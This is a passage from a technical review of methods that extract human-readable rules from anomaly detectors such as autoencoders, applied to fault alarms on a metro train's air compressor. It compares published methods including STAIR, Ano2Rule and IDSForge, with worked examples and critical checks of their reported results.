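She also points out that an explanation can reproduce a model's output while using different inputs. Her example is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested again. Even if the model uses only age and criminal history, a surrogate could imitate it with a rule about race, because race is correlated with both. The rules without the flowmeter have the same problem. The oil temperature rule matches the alarms for the air leak perfectly, but this does not show that the detector used oil temperature.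 It was probably responding to the air flow.

The case for keeping the autoencoder is that nobody had a reason to single out the flowmeter on the morning of 4 June. Jakobs and colleagues found the rule only after the detector, which had learned from normal data alone, had labelled the leak. An engineer could have used the same normal data to set an upper limit for each of the 60 window summaries. But if normal operation broke each limit just once a year, on different days, the workshop would get 60 false alarms a year, more than one a week. The autoencoder detected the leak without so many false alarms, and its labels showed which of the 60 limits was worth keeping.

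Rudin accepts that black boxes can be useful for discovering knowledge from data, for instance to find out what level of performance is possible, but not usually as the final product of that process. She adds that an interpretable model might find the same patterns if someone made the effort to build it. However, her examples mostly come from fields with many recorded outcomes, such as arrests, while a compressor has none until its first recorded failure.

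A newer method makes up for the missing labels by creating artificial anomalies. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (Berghaus, 2026), a large language model wrote and revised a short detection program about 100 times in an hour. Software scored each version by how well it found these anomalies, such as a frozen sensor or a cycle of the wrong length, in otherwise normal data. The best programs describe each window by the strength of its fast and slow rhythms and measure how far that description is from those of normal windows, without training a neural network. On the TSB-AD benchmark, they came first on 9 of 16 groups of datasets by a measure that tolerates small timing errors, while the closest rival, a large pretrained network, came first on three.

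This weakens the argument that only a neural network can do the first round of detection, but the datasets did not include the compressor, so the argument may still hold there. The artificial anomalies also reflect their designer's idea of a fault, and Berghaus warns that the programs may miss other kinds. An engineer can read how such a program works, but its alarm is still a single distance computed from all the sensors, so a mechanic would need a rule to go with it, as with an autoencoder.

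Metro do Porto should probably use both the threshold and the autoencoder. Once a leak has revealed a good threshold, the threshold can be used instead of the autoencoder to detect similar leaks, without waiting for five windows. The autoencoder would still monitor for failures that leave the air flow unchanged.

### Learning from a stored set of alarms

Rules for the yes-or-no target do not have to be learned live. An engineer can run the detector over months of stored data, keep its labels, and learn rules from the whole set at once. Researchers have developed such methods mainly for other detectors, but most need only the input quantities and the labels, so they would work with an autoencoder too.

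In *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*, Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019) applied the idea to one-class support vector machines, which learn a boundary around most of the data and treat whatever lies outside as anomalous. They accept only pure rules, which never cover a training point with the opposite label. Their method with the best coverage sorts the normal points into two clusters and draws a box around each. If a box contains no anomaly, it becomes a rule. Otherwise, the method divides its contents again. They explain an anomaly by giving the change that would move it into one of the boxes.

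These boxes were compared with a decision tree trained on the same labels, across six datasets that included vehicle and call-centre data from the telecoms company Telefónica.

| Average result | Boxes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pure rules | 287 | 7.7 |
| Conditions per rule | 29 | 5.7 |
| Share of the target points that pure rules cover | 83% | 28% |

The boxes cover far more points, but 287 rules with 29 conditions each are too many for a mechanic to read. Since a box has a lower and an upper limit for every numerical quantity, the compressor's 60 window summaries would give up to 120 conditions per rule. The tree's 28% coverage is oddly low and a poor guide to what a tree can do. With the default settings that Barbado and colleagues report, a tree normally keeps splitting until each path contains points of only one class, so it should cover nearly everything. They note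 that their way of handling points exactly on a boundary could affect the results.

Purity on the training points is also weak evidence of purity on other points. When Barbado and colleagues generated artificial points close to typical training examples, the boxes agreed with the support vector machine on only 58% of them.

#### Paying for each condition

A tree that has to be perfect adds a condition for a single window, as the oil leak rule showed. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Summarization via Human Interpretable Rules*, instead make the learner pay for length. Their method, STAIR, looks for the rule set that maximizes

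$$S=\frac{\sum_r n_r\,(1-H_r)}{\sum_r L_r+M}$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of examples that rule $r$ covers, and $L_r$ is the number of different quantities it tests. $H_r$ is the entropy of the labels, which is 0 if they are all the same and 1 if they are evenly mixed. The numerator rewards pure rules, and the denominator penalizes long ones. Without the stabilizer $M$, the length grows faster than the purity and the learner stops after a few splits.

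STAIR adjusts $M$ by itself. Let $A$ be the current numerator and $B$ the current total length. A split that adds $\Delta E$ to the numerator and $\Delta L$ to the length improves the objective if

$$\frac{A+\Delta E}{B+\Delta L+M}>\frac{A}{B+M}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad M>A\,\frac{\Delta L}{\Delta E}-B$$

The split with the smallest $\Delta L/\Delta E$ therefore needs the smallest $M$. STAIR makes that split, raises $M$ just enough to justify it, and repeats.

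This favours quantities that a rule already uses. If a rule tests only the flowmeter, splitting it at another flowmeter threshold gives two rules that still test one quantity each, so the total length grows by one. Splitting it on the oil temperature gives two rules that test two quantities each, so the total length grows by three. The oil temperature split must therefore improve the purity more than three times as much to be chosen.

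STAIR stops adding conditions when its rules reach a chosen F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of real alarms that the rules catch). With a target of 0.8, it would have stopped before adding a condition for just one of the hundreds of windows in a three-day oil leak.

Deng and colleagues tested STAIR on ten datasets, using labels from the local outlier factor, a detector that flags points whose surroundings are sparser than those of their neighbours. They measured the total length of the rules each method needed to reach an F1 score of about 0.8. L-STAIR, in the last column, is a variant that first divides the data into groups.

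| Dataset | Shortest of seven earlier methods | STAIR | L-STAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 1,393 | 957 | 440 |
| Forest cover | 4,689 | 4,657 | 402 |
| Handwritten digits | 257 | 187 | 60 |
| Mammography | 65 | 66 | 24 |
| Diabetes | 12 | 12 | 10 |

STAIR's headline 79.3% reduction in rule length is relative to the longest rule set on the network data. Compared with the best earlier method, the reduction is 31%, and on several datasets there is hardly any. Even the shorter rule sets are mostly too long to read from start to finish. This may be partly due to the detector, the local outlier factor, which compares each point with its neighbours. The same flow could therefore be normal in one region of the data and abnormal in another, which a few boxes cannot describe.

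L-STAIR reduces rule length the most. It learns a separate small tree for each group, then moves points between groups to reduce the trees' mistakes while keeping each group compact. On the forest data, it used 117 rules across five groups. However, the reported length leaves out the step of finding an alarm's group. Since no rules define the groups, a mechanic would need software to determine which tree applies.

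#### Explaining an alarm by a broken regularity

Feng (2023), in *PARs*, keeps the yes-or-no alarm but uses it only to decide when an explanation is due. The rules themselves come from normal data. A predicate-based association rule states what should hold when certain conditions are met, for example:

*If the mean motor current is above 6, then the TP2 maximum is above 8.*

A window in which the motor works hard but the pressure stays low breaks this rule, and the broken rule serves as the explanation for the alarm. The mechanic can also learn from it what the readings should have been, which a rule about high flow would not show.

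To choose thresholds without any failures to learn from, the method trains decision trees to predict each quantity from the others and reuses the thresholds that reduce the uncertainty most. It then searches for combinations of conditions that often occur together. A combination becomes a rule if its support and confidence are high enough. Support is the share of all windows in which both parts of the rule hold, and confidence is the share of windows satisfying the "if" part that also satisfy the "then" part. Feng requires support above 1% in all but the smallest datasets and confidence above 90%, with at most four conditions in the "if" part. Simple range rules catch individually extreme values by limiting each numerical quantity to within three standard deviations of its mean.

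When an alarm arrives, the method ranks the rules that the window breaks by

$$\frac{\text{support}-0.01}{0.99}+5\times\frac{\text{confidence}-0.9}{0.1}$$

Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 normal windows satisfy the "if" part above, and 2,800 of those satisfy the "then" part. The rule has a support of 0.28, a confidence of 0.933 and a score of about 1.9. A rarer rule that holds in 500 of 505 cases scores about 4.5. If a window breaks both rules, the mechanic sees the rarer, more dependable one first.

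Looking up an explanation is fast because the search takes place in advance. Feng tested the method on 17 datasets with two detectors, one of them an autoencoder, and compared it with Anchors, which builds a rule for each alarm by querying the detector about many altered copies of it. Finding the top five association rules took 0.22 seconds on average, compared with 26 seconds for Anchors. When Feng used the explanation of one anomaly to detect others, the association rules averaged an F1 score of 0.42, compared with 0.23 for Anchors. Risca and colleagues cite both this method and STAIR as models for the rules they learned from their weaving loom's detectors.

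Feng states that these rules explain why the data are abnormal, not why the detector raised the alarm. They are therefore not a surrogate for the detector, and the data behind a false alarm may break none of them. On 12 of the 17 datasets, the method found a broken rule for every true anomaly, and it found one less often for false alarms. An engineer could therefore use the rules to check an alarm. If the data behind it break no rule about normal operation, the alarm deserves a closer look before the train goes to the workshop.

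## Learning rules for normal behaviour and treating the rest as anomalous

Learning most of the rules described so far requires data from a failure. A new train has no recorded failures, and a future failure may look nothing like earlier ones. The alternative is to describe the data that the detector accepts as normal and treat everything else as anomalous. Each rule then sets lower and upper limits on the input quantities and labels any window within those limits "normal". A window is anomalous if it satisfies none of the rules.

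Barbado and colleagues' boxes, described in the last section, also enclose normal points. However, their method divides a box only when it finds an anomaly inside, so it would rarely divide boxes built from the training windows, almost none of which a good autoencoder flags. Drawing each box tightly around those windows would cause false alarms. If a quantity has 1,000 independent past values, the next normal value falls outside their range with probability 2/1,001. If each window is summarised by 60 such quantities, all independent, about 11% of normal windows would fall outside at least one limit. The limits therefore have to be wider, but the training data do not show how much wider.

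Probing the detector, which means feeding it artificial inputs and recording which ones it rejects, can supply the missing information. *Ano2Rule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of probing for anomaly detectors and extends a conference paper, *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023). Both papers come from network security, where operators have plenty of ordinary traffic and few examples of attacks.

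### Dividing normal operation into groups

Normal data rarely fit one box. A server handles web pages, email and databases, and a compressor idles and works under load. Ano2Rule therefore starts with a decision tree that divides the training data into groups. There are no labels to split on, so the tree uses the detector's score, $f(x)$, which is high for inputs that look normal. (A reconstruction error first has to be converted, for example to $e^{-\text{error}}$.) At each node, the tree chooses the quantity and threshold with the largest gain:

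$$\text{gain}=I(N)-\frac{|N_l|}{|N|}I(N_l)-\frac{|N_r|}{|N|}I(N_r),\qquad I=2p(1-p)$$

Here $N$ is the set of examples at the node, $N_l$ and $N_r$ are the examples on each side of the split, and $p$ is the average score in a set. Suppose 60 idling windows score 0.9 and 40 windows under load score 0.7. The average is 0.82, so $I(N)$ is 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 ≈ 0.295. The idling side has an $I$ of 0.18 and the loaded side 0.42. The gain is

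$$0.295-0.6\times 0.18-0.4\times 0.42\approx 0.019$$

This gain works out to exactly twice the variance reduction of the scores, so the tree picks the same splits as AMRules would if its target were the score. The tree stops splitting a node when it has one example, when all its scores are nearly equal, or when it reaches a maximum depth. Li and colleagues found that a maximum depth of 15 worked best.

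The criterion cannot separate normal states that the autoencoder rebuilds equally well. If idling and loaded windows have the same scores, for example, the gain from splitting them is zero, and both states end up in one box along with the empty space between them. A well-trained autoencoder makes this more likely, since it rebuilds all normal states well. This did little harm in the published tests, because the tree itself contributed little. When Li and colleagues removed the tree in the 2023 paper, fidelity fell from 0.9856 to 0.9735 on one dataset and from 0.9840 to 0.9784 on another.

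### Pushing a box out to the detector's boundary

In each leaf of the tree, Ano2Rule draws the smallest box around the training examples that the detector accepts. It then moves the faces outward one quantity at a time:

1. It places several starting points, called explorers, at random on the face.
2. Around each explorer it draws random probes just outside the box and runs them through the detector.
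3. It keeps the probes with the lowest scores and estimates from each pair of explorer and probe whether the score rises or falls along the quantity.
4. It moves each explorer to the midpoint of the pair, plus a fixed step in the direction where the score falls.
5. It repeats this until the detector rejects a probe, and puts the new limit there.

For an explorer at $x$ and a probe at $\hat{x}$, the next position along the quantity is

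$$x_{\text{next}}=\frac{x+\hat{x}}{2}-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{f(x)-f(\hat{x})}{x-\hat{x}}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the search reaches its maximum number of rounds and the score has hardly changed, Ano2Rule concludes that the quantity doesn't matter in this group and sets no limit on it.

Take an invented detector whose error depends on the mean oil temperature $T$ and the flowmeter maximum $F$:

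$$e=0.1+0.05\,(F-13)^2+0.01\,(T-63)^2$$

It rejects errors above 1. The training windows in one leaf span 60 to 66 °C and 12 to 15 m³/h, and these ranges form the starting box. With a step of 0.5, one explorer on the upper flow face might move as follows.

| Round | Explorer ($T$, $F$) | Error | Probe ($T$, $F$) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0, 15.0 | 0.30 | 64.0, 15.8 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 63.5, 15.9 | 0.52 | 64.0, 16.6 | 0.76 |
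| 3 | 63.75, 16.75 | 0.81 | 64.0, 17.4 | 1.08 |

The third probe has an error above 1, so the upper limit on the flow becomes 17.4. This is slightly too generous, since at 64 °C the detector already rejects flows above 17.2. If the other faces stop at 8.8 m³/h, 54 °C and 72 °C, the rule is:

*If mean oil temperature is between 54 and 72 and flowmeter maximum is between 8.8 and 17.4, then normal.*

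The conditions on the path from the top of the tree to this leaf apply as well.

The enlarged box is inaccurate at its corners. At 71 °C and 17 m³/h, the detector's error is 1.54, which raises an alarm, but the rule classifies the window as normal. This detector accepts an elliptical region, and about a fifth of the box lies outside it. The problem gets much worse with more quantities, because an ellipse fills 79% of the rectangle drawn around it, while its ten-dimensional equivalent fills only 0.25% of its box. Real windows don't spread evenly through the box, so the rules can still agree with the detector on most of them. But the rules would miss a fault that pushes several readings moderately far at once without taking any of them past its own limit.

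### How closely the boxes follow the detector

Li and colleagues tested Ano2Rule on four detectors, using four public datasets of network traffic. Each example is one connection, described by 30 to 80 statistics such as the mean packet size. They trained the detectors on normal traffic only and measured fidelity as the share of test examples on which the rules and the detector agree. The last column gives the best result on the autoencoder among five earlier methods, including Barbado and colleagues' boxes, a decision tree trained on sampled inputs, and explanations from LIME combined into one model.

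| Dataset | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | One-class support vector machine | Isolation forest | Best earlier method, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.9835 | 0.9620 | 0.9275 | 1.00 | 0.6918 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.9954 | 0.8962 | 0.9929 | 0.9947 | 0.5838 |
| TON-IoT | 0.9996 | 0.9995 | 0.9511 | 1.00 | 0.9750 |
| CIC-IoT | 0.9265 | 0.9310 | 0.9670 | 0.8880 | 0.8975 |

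According to the paper's text, every fidelity exceeds 0.95 and more than half exceed 0.99, but in its table five of the sixteen are below 0.95 and only seven are above 0.99. The sentence may date from an earlier draft. The results for the first three datasets are the same as in 2023, and CIC-IoT, the only new dataset, is the hardest. On that dataset, earlier methods did better than Ano2Rule for the variational autoencoder and the isolation forest, although one earlier method scored 0.889 for the autoencoder without detecting any attacks.

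The autoencoder results are still strong. The earlier methods also had only normal data, and most of them cannot place a boundary without data from both sides of it. The decision tree samples new inputs and queries the detector, but it reached only 0.533 on CIC-IDS2017. Random queries are evidently not enough in 80 dimensions, and it helps to start from the normal data and work outwards.

Fidelity does not measure how much trouble false alarms would cause. On CIC-IoT, the rules for the autoencoder rejected 7.2% of the normal connections. At that rate, a compressor with 288 windows a day would have about 21 false rejections. Smoothing would remove isolated ones, but not five in a row caused by an afternoon of unusual but harmless operation.

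The evidence for probing is somewhat unclear. When Li and colleagues kept the tree but used the tight boxes without probing, fidelity was 0.9652 on CIC-IDS2017 but only 0.0647 on TON-IoT. The published algorithm shouldn't be able to produce the second result. Probing only enlarges a box, and the enlarged boxes rejected every attack, so the tight ones must too. A fidelity of 0.0647 matches the share of normal connections in a test set with all 893,006 attacks and a fifth of the 309,086 normal connections. The rules in that run therefore seem to have accepted everything, which suggests a bug or code that differs from the description. The gain of two percentage points on CIC-IDS2017 is probably a better measure of what probing adds.

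In the 2023 paper, noise or mislabelled attacks were also added to the training data, up to 10% of it. The rules' fidelity to the autoencoder stayed above 0.97. Fidelity measures how closely the rules copy the autoencoder, not how well they detect anomalies. If the autoencoder has learned to treat an unnoticed leak as normal, faithful rules will too.

The rule sets can be small. *Genos* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same tree and probing method to run detectors on network switches, which can check limits very quickly but do not support division, floating-point arithmetic or loops. It needed between 17 and 29 rules per detector and reports an overall fidelity of 97.79%. The *Genos* version also turns any leaf in which the detector rejects every training example into a rule for anomalies.

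### Other ways to find the boundary

Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Dissect Black Box* (2024), replaced the probing with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a value at a new point from nearby known values, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. Their method, SCD-Tree, builds a similar tree and then fits a Gaussian process to the examples in each leaf. The known values are 1 for examples that the detector accepts and 0 for those it rejects. For each quantity, SCD-Tree extends the range beyond the data, predicts the values there, and keeps the longest interval in which the model predicts with confidence that the data are normal.

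The detector never has to process an artificial input, which would be a real advantage for sensor windows. But the method has little to go on when a leaf contains only accepted examples. With one accepted example and no noise, the predicted value at distance $d$ is

$$\mu(d)=e^{-d^2/2l^2}$$

where $l$ is the distance over which the model assumes that values stay similar. The prediction falls to 0.5 at $d\approx 1.18\,l$, whichever detector produced the labels. The margin around the data then reflects the choice of $l$ and reveals nothing about where the autoencoder would raise an alarm.

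On CIC-IDS2017, SCD-Tree reached a fidelity of 0.9431 for an autoencoder, compared with 0.8428 without the Gaussian step. Ano2Rule's 0.9835 is higher, but each paper trained its own detectors and divided the data differently. The 22 rules are short, averaging 4.83 conditions, presumably because most quantities get no usable limit. The figures for a variational autoencoder on CIC-IoT match those on CIC-IDS to four decimal places, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

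Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rules Refine the Riddle*, present GEAD, which also extracts a rule set from a deep anomaly detector. They applied it to network intrusion and system logs, and used the rules to compare what a detector had learned with what an expert knows, to find differences between detectors, and to combine a detector with expert knowledge. They also deployed it in a SCADA system, which operators use to supervise industrial plant. Tsinghua University's *Research Team of INSC Wins Distinguished Artifact Award* (2024) names the electricity company State Grid Shanghai as a partner, so the system may have belonged to the power grid. This is the closest any of these methods has come to industrial machinery, but the summary of the work gives no figures from the trial.

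GEAD may also be the closest to a sequence autoencoder. A system log is a sequence of events, and many log detectors use recurrent networks. GEAD was probably tested on a sequence model, but Han and colleagues' summary does not confirm this because it names only the application, not the type of network. Even such a test would answer only part of the question for a compressor, because a log entry is one of a limited number of event types, whereas a pressure reading can take any value and has to be consistent with the readings before it.

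### Building the boxes into the detector

In *IDSForge*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder rather than extract rules from a finished detector. The encoder produces a lower and an upper limit for each input feature, which together form a box around the example. The decoder has to rebuild the example from a random point inside that box. For instance, one connection with a mean packet length of 512 bytes and 14 forward packets gets limits of 430 to 610 bytes and 9 to 22 packets.

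Training must keep the boxes from shrinking to points or growing to cover everything. One of its five objectives minimizes a box's volume divided by the number of examples inside, and another penalizes narrow limits using the negative logarithm of each width. For example, a box with widths of 0.2 and 0.1 on rescaled features and 40 examples inside has a volume per example of 0.02 / 40 = 0.0005. Doubling the first width to take in ten more examples raises this to 0.04 / 50 = 0.0008, which is worse, but lowers the penalty for narrowness from 3.9 to 3.2. The balance between these two objectives determines how far the rules extend beyond the data. Without the volume objective, the F1 score on CIC-IDS2017 fell by 27.5 points.

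After training, software merges the boxes into a rule set, and detection no longer needs the neural network. The rules reached F1 scores of at least 98.79% on six datasets. Their fidelity is 100% by definition, since the rules are the detector. Fu and colleagues contrast this with SCD-Tree, which they reran on an ordinary autoencoder. SCD-Tree agreed with the autoencoder on 92.83% to 94.75% of connections, close to the original result.

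This is roughly what Rudin recommends, a model that needs no surrogate. But people who can check a model one rule at a time may not be able to grasp it as a whole. IDSForge needed 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS2017, even though it used only eight features. It also cannot explain an autoencoder that a railway already runs. To use it on the compressor, an engineer would have to replace the sequence autoencoder with one that takes window summaries as input, which would lose the order of the readings.

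### Normal boxes compared with rules for high error

Boxes around normal operation can be learned before the first failure and don't depend on what that failure looks like. The rule "flowmeter maximum above 16.05" would miss a worn motor that draws too much current while air flow stays normal, but a box with an upper limit on motor current could catch it. Li and colleagues' *Genos* experiments on network traffic support this advantage. Rules extracted without any attack data detected every example of all nine attack types in TON-IoT. Those attacks may be easier to separate from normal data than a slow leak, since many differ from normal traffic by orders of magnitude.

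Each box can have up to 120 limits, so ten boxes can have 1,200, which is too many for workshop staff to read as a description of the compressor. So many limits also cause more false alarms. Probing reduces these by moving the limits out to where the detector would raise an alarm anyway, but each extra limit is still another chance for a harmless window to fall outside.

Readers also have to do more work to interpret a broken limit. For a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, Li and colleagues list three broken limits, such as a mean packet size of 57 where normal traffic has more than 102. An expert can recognize the attack from these, but the rules contain only the normal ranges. In the 2023 version, Li and colleagues wrote the interpretations themselves and note that security experts might disagree. Some of the newer examples are also wrong. One says that a variance of 87,446.91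 breaks the limit "at most 107,333.64", although it is within that limit.

A mechanic has the same difficulty when oil temperature, motor current and flow are all outside their limits during an alarm, since the cause could be a leak that keeps the compressor running or a fault in the compressor itself. The mechanic can rank the sensors by their distance from the limits, but can't identify the faulty part that way. A rule learned from an earlier leak at least comes with a maintenance report that identifies the part. Metro do Porto could start monitoring a new train with normal boxes and add a short failure rule after each confirmed fault. The boxes would then mainly handle alarms that no failure rule covers.

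### What probing would require for sensor windows

The published results do not establish whether this would work on a sequence autoencoder. The tests used tables of traffic statistics, where each example is a short list of numbers and the detector's input is exactly that list. Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to such data and say that sequential text, for example, would have to be converted first. They mention a recurrent autoencoder among the models they evaluated, but their tables contain no results for it. Li and colleagues leave manufacturing monitoring to future work.

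Producing the windows that Ano2Rule would send through the autoencoder is harder than finding the computing time to process them. With ten leaves, 60 summaries, two faces per summary, eight explorers, ten probes each and twenty rounds, there would be about 1.9 million windows, which a small network could process as a one-off job.

A box for the compressor limits summaries of a window's readings, while the autoencoder needs all 28,800 readings. Testing a probe such as "flowmeter maximum 17.4" therefore requires constructing a full window with that maximum, and countless windows have it. As with the steady and jumping pressure series, windows with identical summaries can have very different errors. The same probe can therefore produce an error above or below the threshold, depending on how someone fills in the readings.

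Many combinations of summaries match no possible window. A digital sensor's mean determines its variance, and a random draw of the two will almost never satisfy that relation. For an analogue sensor, the variance cannot exceed (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum), so a pressure between 8 and 10 bar with a mean of 9 cannot have a variance above 1. Dropping redundant summaries and rejecting impossible draws would avoid these combinations.

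Physics rules out most of what remains. The motor doesn't draw 7 A while the compressor takes in no air, and the pressures at the panel and in the tanks rise and fall together. Ano2Rule tests one face at a time, so it would raise the panel pressure with little or no matching change in the tanks. The training data contain no such mismatch, so the autoencoder might reconstruct the window badly after a shift of 0.2 bar. The upper limit would then stop just above the training data, although a window in which both pressures were 0.5 bar higher might be acceptable. The autoencoder might also reconstruct the impossible window well, and the limit would end up far too high. These errors matter because the limits set using impossible windows would also apply to real ones.

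A more promising approach is to edit recorded windows instead of inventing new ones. To test the upper limit on air flow, an engineer could take a normal window and add a simulated leak of increasing size. All the affected sensors would have to change together. If ordinary use lowers the tank pressure from 10 to 8.2 bar in ten minutes, a leak that doubles the outflow causes the same drop in about five, so the motor current and the control signals have to switch at new times. The engineer would run each version through the autoencoder, recompute the summaries, and note the flow at which the error first exceeds the threshold. With 200 windows, twelve kinds of change and twenty strengths, this takes 48,000 runs instead of 1.9 million.

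The crossing point will differ from window to window. If it ranges from 15.5 to 18 m³/h, a limit of 15.5 makes the rules reject some windows that the detector accepts, and a limit of 18 makes them accept some that it rejects. The spread shows how much fidelity the summaries lose at that limit.

Editing windows weakens the main argument for normal boxes because the engineer can simulate only the changes they think of. The limits would be well placed for leaks and overheating but would remain guesses for everything else. Recorded windows from other trains and seasons would help, since they contain physically possible combinations that nobody thought to simulate.

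Probing would be easiest to try on Gama and colleagues' detector, because its autoencoder takes the same 51 cycle features as the rules. A probe would then be a list of 51 numbers that the network can process directly, so the engineer would no longer have to reconstruct half an hour of readings for each one. The features would still have to be consistent with one another.

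## Finding the rule behind an alarm and the sensors it names

Once a workshop has a rule set, the first step in explaining an alarm is to find the rules that apply. Software computes the rule quantities for the window that triggered the alarm, tests them against every rule, and prints the rules whose conditions all hold. Each condition contains a sensor's name, and a parts table, such as the earlier table of the compressor unit's signals, shows which part of the unit that sensor belongs to.

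On 28 February 2022, Gama and colleagues' detector raised an alarm at 15:16, and this rule covered the compressor cycle behind it:

*If B3_TP2 is at most 5.0 and MA1_Oil is at most 0.9, then the reconstruction error is high.*

B3_TP2 is the compressor pressure at the start of the emptying phase, and MA1_Oil is some measure of the oil temperature. The parts table assigns both sensors to the compressor, so a mechanic who followed it would check the compressor first. But the failure that day was the burst pipe described earlier, not a compressor fault.

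### What the published rules test

Gama and colleagues print seven rules from the set they learned with over-sampling. MC stands for motor current, B3 to B7 are parts of the emptying phase, and the thresholds seem to be measured in standard deviations from the average.

| Rule | Conditions | Part of the unit | Linked fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B5_MC above 8.0, B7_H1 above −2.0 | Compressor, air control panel | Air leak |
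| 1 | B3_TP2 above 2.2 and at most 5.0, MA1_Oil at most 0.9, MA2_Oil above −0.1 | Compressor | Air leak |
| 2 | B5_MC above 7.9, MA1_Oil at most −2.1 | Compressor | Air leak |
| 3 | B3_MC above 2.9 | Compressor | Air leak |
| 4 | B4_MC above −0.3, B7_TP2 at most −0.1 | Compressor | Air leak |
| 10 | Max_Oil above 0.9, Med_DV above −3.2 | Compressor, air dryer | Oil leak |
| 11 | MA1_Oil at most 1.2, B4_TP2 at most 0.9 | Compressor | Oil leak |

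Gama and colleagues locate the air leak after the air control panel, yet all five air leak rules test compressor sensors. This is because a leak drains the tanks, so the compressor has to run when it should be idle. Rules 0, 2 and 3 describe this as a high motor current during the emptying phase. An engineer can recognize a leak from these rules by considering the sensor, the direction of the change and the phase together. The parts table uses only the sensor, so it points to the compressor.

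Some conditions exclude too few cycles to count in the lookup. If the quantities are normally distributed, 98% of ordinary cycles satisfy "B7_H1 above −2.0" and 99.9% satisfy "Med_DV above −3.2", yet the second condition would add the air dryer to the mechanic's list. Before consulting the parts table, software could drop any condition that at least, say, 95% of ordinary cycles satisfy.

Rule 11 has a more serious problem. Gama and colleagues explain that a higher oil temperature means less oil in the system, which fits Rule 10. But Rule 11 requires that neither the oil temperature nor the compressor pressure be unusually high. If these quantities were independent and normally distributed, about 72% of ordinary cycles would satisfy the rule.

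### The three alarms of 2022

The next table sets the three published alarms beside the maintenance reports, whose failure periods Queiroz lists.

| | 28 February | 22 March | 30 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of alarm | 15:16 | 11:48 | 12:17 |
| Reconstruction error | 3.83 | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Conditions | B3_TP2 at most 5.0, MA1_Oil at most 0.9 | B1_H1 above 1.5 | MA1_Oil at most 1.2, B4_TP2 at most 0.9 |
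| Part according to the parts table | Compressor | Air control panel | Compressor |
| Reported fault | Burst pipe to the brakes and other equipment | Faulty pilot valve that opened the air dryer's drain pipes | Oil leak at the compressor |
| Reported start | 28 February, 21:53 | 23 March, 14:54 | 30 May, 12:00 |

The February alarm came more than six hours before the reported start. Gama and colleagues say that the rule includes the oil temperature because the compressor was working constantly, but the condition sets an upper limit on the temperature, which hot oil would exceed. The rule looks like an early form of Rule 1 in the published list, which has the same two conditions and two more. One of the two that the February rule lacks, B3_TP2 above 2.2, makes Rule 1 fit a leak, because it means that the compressor pressure is still high after filling should have stopped.

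The March rule is the most useful of the three. B1 is the start of the filling phase, so the rule describes an unusually high H1 reading as the compressor begins to fill the tanks. Gama and colleagues interpret this as air escaping through open valves, which agrees with the maintenance report. The alarm also came 27 hours before the reported start of the failure. But the faulty part is still hard to identify. The parts table assigns H1 to the air control panel, while the discussion of the rule places it in the compressor module. The same paper attributes the failure to the control system, while the maintenance report attributes it to the air dryer's pilot valve.

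In May, the lookup leads to the right part, the compressor, 17 minutes after the reported start. This is weak evidence for the rule, since every rule in the printed list includes a compressor sensor. The rule also requires only that the oil temperature and the pressure are not unusually high.

Gama and colleagues conclude that the rules correctly identified the cause in all three cases, but on a strict reading of the parts table, only one is right. They also credit the Towers and oil level signals with revealing the failures, though neither signal appears in any printed rule. An engineer who already knew about the faults could make sense of the February and March rules, but nobody tested whether a mechanic could have found the faults from the rules.

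A better lookup table would connect patterns to faults. For example, "high motor current while the tanks empty" would lead to "check for an air leak downstream", and "high H1 while the tanks fill" to "check the drain valves". The workshop would have to write these entries itself, but a unit with sixteen signals would not need many.

### When several rules apply, or none does

A cycle can satisfy rules for different faults. For example, if B3_TP2 is 3.0, B4_TP2 is 0.5, and both oil measures are 0.5, the cycle satisfies both Rule 1, for an air leak, and Rule 11, for an oil leak. If the rules are ordered, the mechanic sees only Rule 1 because it comes first, but if they are unordered, the mechanic sees both and has to choose.

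The order of the rules depends on their age, which is a poor reason to prefer one explanation. The software could instead start with the rule that covers the fewest ordinary cycles, since its conditions are the most informative about what is unusual. Rule 1 would still come first, because under the same assumption of normal distributions it covers at most 1.4% of ordinary cycles, compared with 72% for Rule 11.

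If only the default rule covers the alarm, there are no sensors to look up. It is then safer to report that no rule applies and to use one of the methods below, which examine the window directly. If the software printed the closest matching rule instead, a new kind of fault would appear under an old fault's description.

A rule can also contain the right sensor but suggest the wrong direction. Queiroz looked up the rules for each second of one minute during the MetroPT2 oil leak. For the first four seconds, the rule was "oil temperature above 68.4", which fits the fault. For the rest of the minute, it was "flowmeter at most 26.3", although the leak had made the air flow rise sharply, at times above 30. A mechanic could easily conclude that the flow was too low.

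Queiroz explains that such a condition shows why the reconstruction error is not even higher. In the minute of the air leak he examined, for instance, the error was about 36, but it reached 60 at other times. The limit on the flow separates bad readings from worse ones. The display could avoid the misunderstanding by comparing the reading with normal operation instead of the rule's threshold. "Air flow 24, normally below 10" is clearer than "flowmeter at most 26.3", though both can describe the same second.

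### Looking up a rule of normality

Rules that describe normal operation need a different lookup because an abnormal window usually satisfies none of them. The software has to choose one rule for comparison and list the limits that the window breaks. In Li and colleagues' Ano2Rule, the window passes down the decision tree to a leaf, and the comparison uses that leaf's rule. A quantity $x$ with lower limit $l$ and upper limit $u$ gets the score

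$$w=\begin{cases}x-u & \text{if } x>u\\ l-x & \text{if } x<l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The flood of traffic from the last section, a denial-of-service attack, breaks three lower limits. The detector in this example was a one-class support vector machine, but the lookup would be the same for an autoencoder.

| Quantity | Lower limit | Value in the attack | Score | Score as a share of the limit |
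|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean packet size | 101.68 | 57.33 | 44.35 | 44% |
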